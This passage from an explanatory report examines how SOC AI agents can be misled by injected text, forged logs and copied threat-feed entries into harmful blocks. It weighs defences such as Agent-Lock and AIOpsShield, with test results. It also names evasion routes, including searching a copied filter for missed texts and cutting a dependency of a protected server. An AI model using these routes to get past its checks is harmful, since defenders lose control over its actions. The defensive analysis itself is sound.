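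Requiring evidence from a different source would help more. A forged scan appears in the firewall's log but leaves no login or running program on the machine it supposedly attacked. If the SOC required a matching record from that machine's EDR software, the forged scan would not lead to a block. A real scan would not lead to a block either, but a scan does little damage unless an attack follows it.

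### Ten listings but only two events

The natural safeguard against a bad feed entry is to wait until other sources confirm it. *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* (2026), for example, describes a phishing detector that treats the number of feeds listing an indicator as a sign of corroboration. But if the feeds copy from one another, as antivirus companies did, that number can rise without any new observation.

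MISP, free software that many organisations use to share indicators, lets users record a "sighting" when they see an indicator themselves. Sightings make an indicator more credible, but one user can record several for the same item, according to *Sightings* by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. Counting sightings by organisation is a better measure, and MISP (2017) described support for this. It also reported that simple counters could not record a false alarm or let an old indicator expire. MISP has since added both features.

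Suppose ten feeds list a domain. One feed analysed an uploaded suspicious file, six copied its verdict, and two ran the same file themselves. The tenth saw the domain in an attack on its own network. The ten listings come from four separate analyses but only two events, the upload and the attack. A rule requiring two independent events would not count the copies or the repeated tests of one file as further events. To apply it, the SOC would need each feed to state what it had observed and what it had copied.

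Counting events still fails if one attacker causes them all, as in the attack on Tor. Independent confirmation therefore protects better against copied verdicts than against forged scans.

Requiring sources to agree before an agent acts can hold back a lot of useful information. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) cites earlier research in which two leading paid suppliers of threat intelligence overlapped by only 2.5–4% on the threat actors they tracked. An organisation that subscribed to both and waited for them to agree would hardly ever act.

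A local test is more practical. The SANS Internet Storm Center recommends testing rules based on shared indicators on recordings of an organisation's own traffic before switching them on. It suggests recording at busy times, such as 8 to 10 in the morning, when employees read email and visit their usual websites. If a rule matches much of that traffic, either the organisation has a serious infection or the indicator is wrong, and someone should find out which before blocking anything. The Storm Center's examples of bad indicators include public DNS servers and link-shortening services.

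### Lists of things that agents must not block

MISP maintains lists of well-known indicators that often cause false alarms, such as the addresses of Akamai, a company that delivers web content for many others. CIRCL's *Warning Lists* explains that MISP can compare new indicators with these lists and reject any matches, or save them without marking them for use in detection. It can also leave matches out when it exports indicators to other systems, but only if the export request specifies this.

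CIRCL warns that a match on a list is "not proof that it is benign or malicious". Attackers also use large cloud services, so permanently exempting those services would give attackers somewhere to hide. Bitcoin's developers had a similar fear when they considered exempting a folder from virus scans. A SOC can avoid much of this problem by using the lists only to prevent automatic blocks and still investigating the activity. The mail service would probably be on such a list, but a small supplier would not.

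Inside the organisation, the equivalent is a list of systems that no agent may isolate or shut down. Agent-Lock enforces such a list for the most critical systems, such as the servers that handle logins. It uses the company's inventory, not logs, to determine which systems are protected, so an attacker's text cannot remove the protection. If a machine is missing from the inventory, Agent-Lock treats it as critical.

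Addington tested Agent-Lock on 50 synthetic incidents, five times each. In the 15 incidents with injected text or forged logs, an unprotected agent took a harmful action in 22% of runs, and Agent-Lock reduced this to zero. The agent's success against real threats fell from 98% to 94%. Only five incidents used forged logs that implicated the company's own systems, so the result is weak evidence of how many variations of that attack would fail.

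An agent can still make a protected server unreachable by blocking a connection the server depends on. Agent-Lock's design includes a rule against any series of actions that would cut off logins or monitoring, but the experiment tested only the checks on individual actions. The list of protected servers also helps an intruder who has already taken one over, because a person has to approve isolating it.

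The table applies each defence to the four inputs. Researchers have tested only some of these combinations, and the other entries are inferred from how the defences work.

| Defence | Injected command | False explanation | Forged sender address | Bad feed entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text filters | Usually stopped | Often passes | Passes | Passes |
| AIOpsShield's neutral labels | Stopped in the fields it covers | Stopped in the fields it covers | Passes | Passes |
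| Targets only from trusted fields | Stopped unless the target is also in a permitted field | Stopped unless the target is also in a permitted field | Passes | Passes if the feed counts as trusted |
| Trusted evidence before action | Usually stopped | May pass if real errors seem to support it | Stopped if the affected machine must confirm the attack | Stopped if a feed entry alone is not enough |
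| Counting independent observations | Little effect | Little effect | Passes if many networks receive the packets | Stopped if the listings share one origin |
| Lists of harmless indicators | Stopped for listed targets | Stopped for listed targets | Stopped for listed targets | Stopped for listed targets |
| Protected systems | Stopped for the organisation's own listed systems | Stopped for the organisation's own listed systems | Stopped for the organisation's own listed systems | Stopped for the organisation's own listed systems |

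### Fewer mistakes, or fewer at once?

A defence can make each agent safer by blocking most malicious inputs and still leave many agents vulnerable to the same input that it misses. Koutidis and colleagues' filter missed 11 of 200 texts. They ran their models with little randomness and describe the results as nearly repeatable, so other organisations with the same filter and settings would probably miss the same 11. An attacker with a copy of the filter could also search for a text that it misses.

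Making the model more resistant to malicious inputs has a similar limit. In the earlier example of 1,000 organisations, each with a 30% chance of error on one bad day, halving that chance would reduce mistakes from about 300 to 150. The correlation would fall too, but all 150 mistakes would still happen on the same day. Caps on automatic actions, which Agent-Lock also includes, would not prevent these simultaneous mistakes either, because each organisation needs to make only one.

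A list of services that agents may not block automatically rules out certain mistakes altogether. If every organisation's list included the mail service, no input could make their agents block it automatically, however similar the agents were. But if all the organisations used the same list, they would all have the same gaps. AIOpsShield's gaps are less likely to coincide because it builds its templates separately for each application, though companies that run the same application could still have the same gaps.

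Local confirmation makes each decision depend on the organisation's own data, which protects organisations from damaging themselves much better than it protects a small business from being blocked by companies it has never dealt with. Nearly every company would find a popular mail service in its traffic and not block it. Few would find a particular small supplier, so most would block it.

Using different models offers limited protection, because models from different companies can share weaknesses. For example, Barnes found that all four models tended to act too readily.

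An organisation could instead require two models to agree before it acts. In the earlier example, 36 of the 180 agents that could act alone (20%) acted wrongly. If a second model also had a 20% chance of error and failed independently on that item, only 4% of the organisations, or about seven, would act wrongly. If it made the same mistakes as the first, 36 still would. The second model could also block some justified actions. If each model alone would contain 90% of real attacks and their failures were independent, both would agree to contain only 81%.

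The second model would add more protection if it received different evidence from the first. One model could be given the logs, and the other only the company's inventory and records from the affected machine. The attacker would then need different material to mislead each model, instead of one text that worked on two similar models.

### What a delay would cost

Staggering responses gives organisations time to learn from the first mistakes. Suppose a vendor let a tenth of its customers act immediately on a new shared indicator and made the rest wait an hour. Of the 36 organisations that would have acted wrongly without the delay, about four would still do so immediately. If one of them noticed the outage and the vendor withdrew the indicator within the hour, the other 32 or so would not act on it.

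This depends on someone noticing, which is much less likely if the blocked company is an unfamiliar supplier. Without a warning system, random delays would spread the mistakes out but not prevent them.

The survey covered by Help Net Security recommends a similar approach for agents in IT operations. The model may only propose changes, and separate software checks them before they reach live systems. A person approves any change that could cause widespread damage, and operators roll out changes in stages so that they can reverse them.

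Waiting delays the response to real attacks. If the indicator were correct, 90% of the vendor's customers would have no automatic block for an hour, which could give an intruder enough time to steal data or reach other machines. In OpenSec, the attacker kept advancing while the agent investigated, so an agent could identify the threat correctly and still act too late.

Shorter checks are much easier to justify. Agent-Lock's checks added an average of 54 milliseconds. Koutidis and colleagues' filter raised the median time for a model call from 0.3 to 14 seconds. They consider this acceptable for incident response but too slow for checking logins as they happen. When they added a smaller, faster model to decide which texts needed the full filter, the median fell to 0.2 seconds, but the system caught only 58% of the malicious texts.

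A SOC could keep much of its speed by delaying only the actions that depend on shared information. If EDR software detected a program encrypting files on a laptop, the agent could isolate that laptop immediately. It could wait for local confirmation or the first customers' results before blocking a domain solely because of a new feed entry. Forged scans would avoid this delay because they look like local observations, so the SOC would still have to require a completed connection or evidence from the affected machine before the agent acts.
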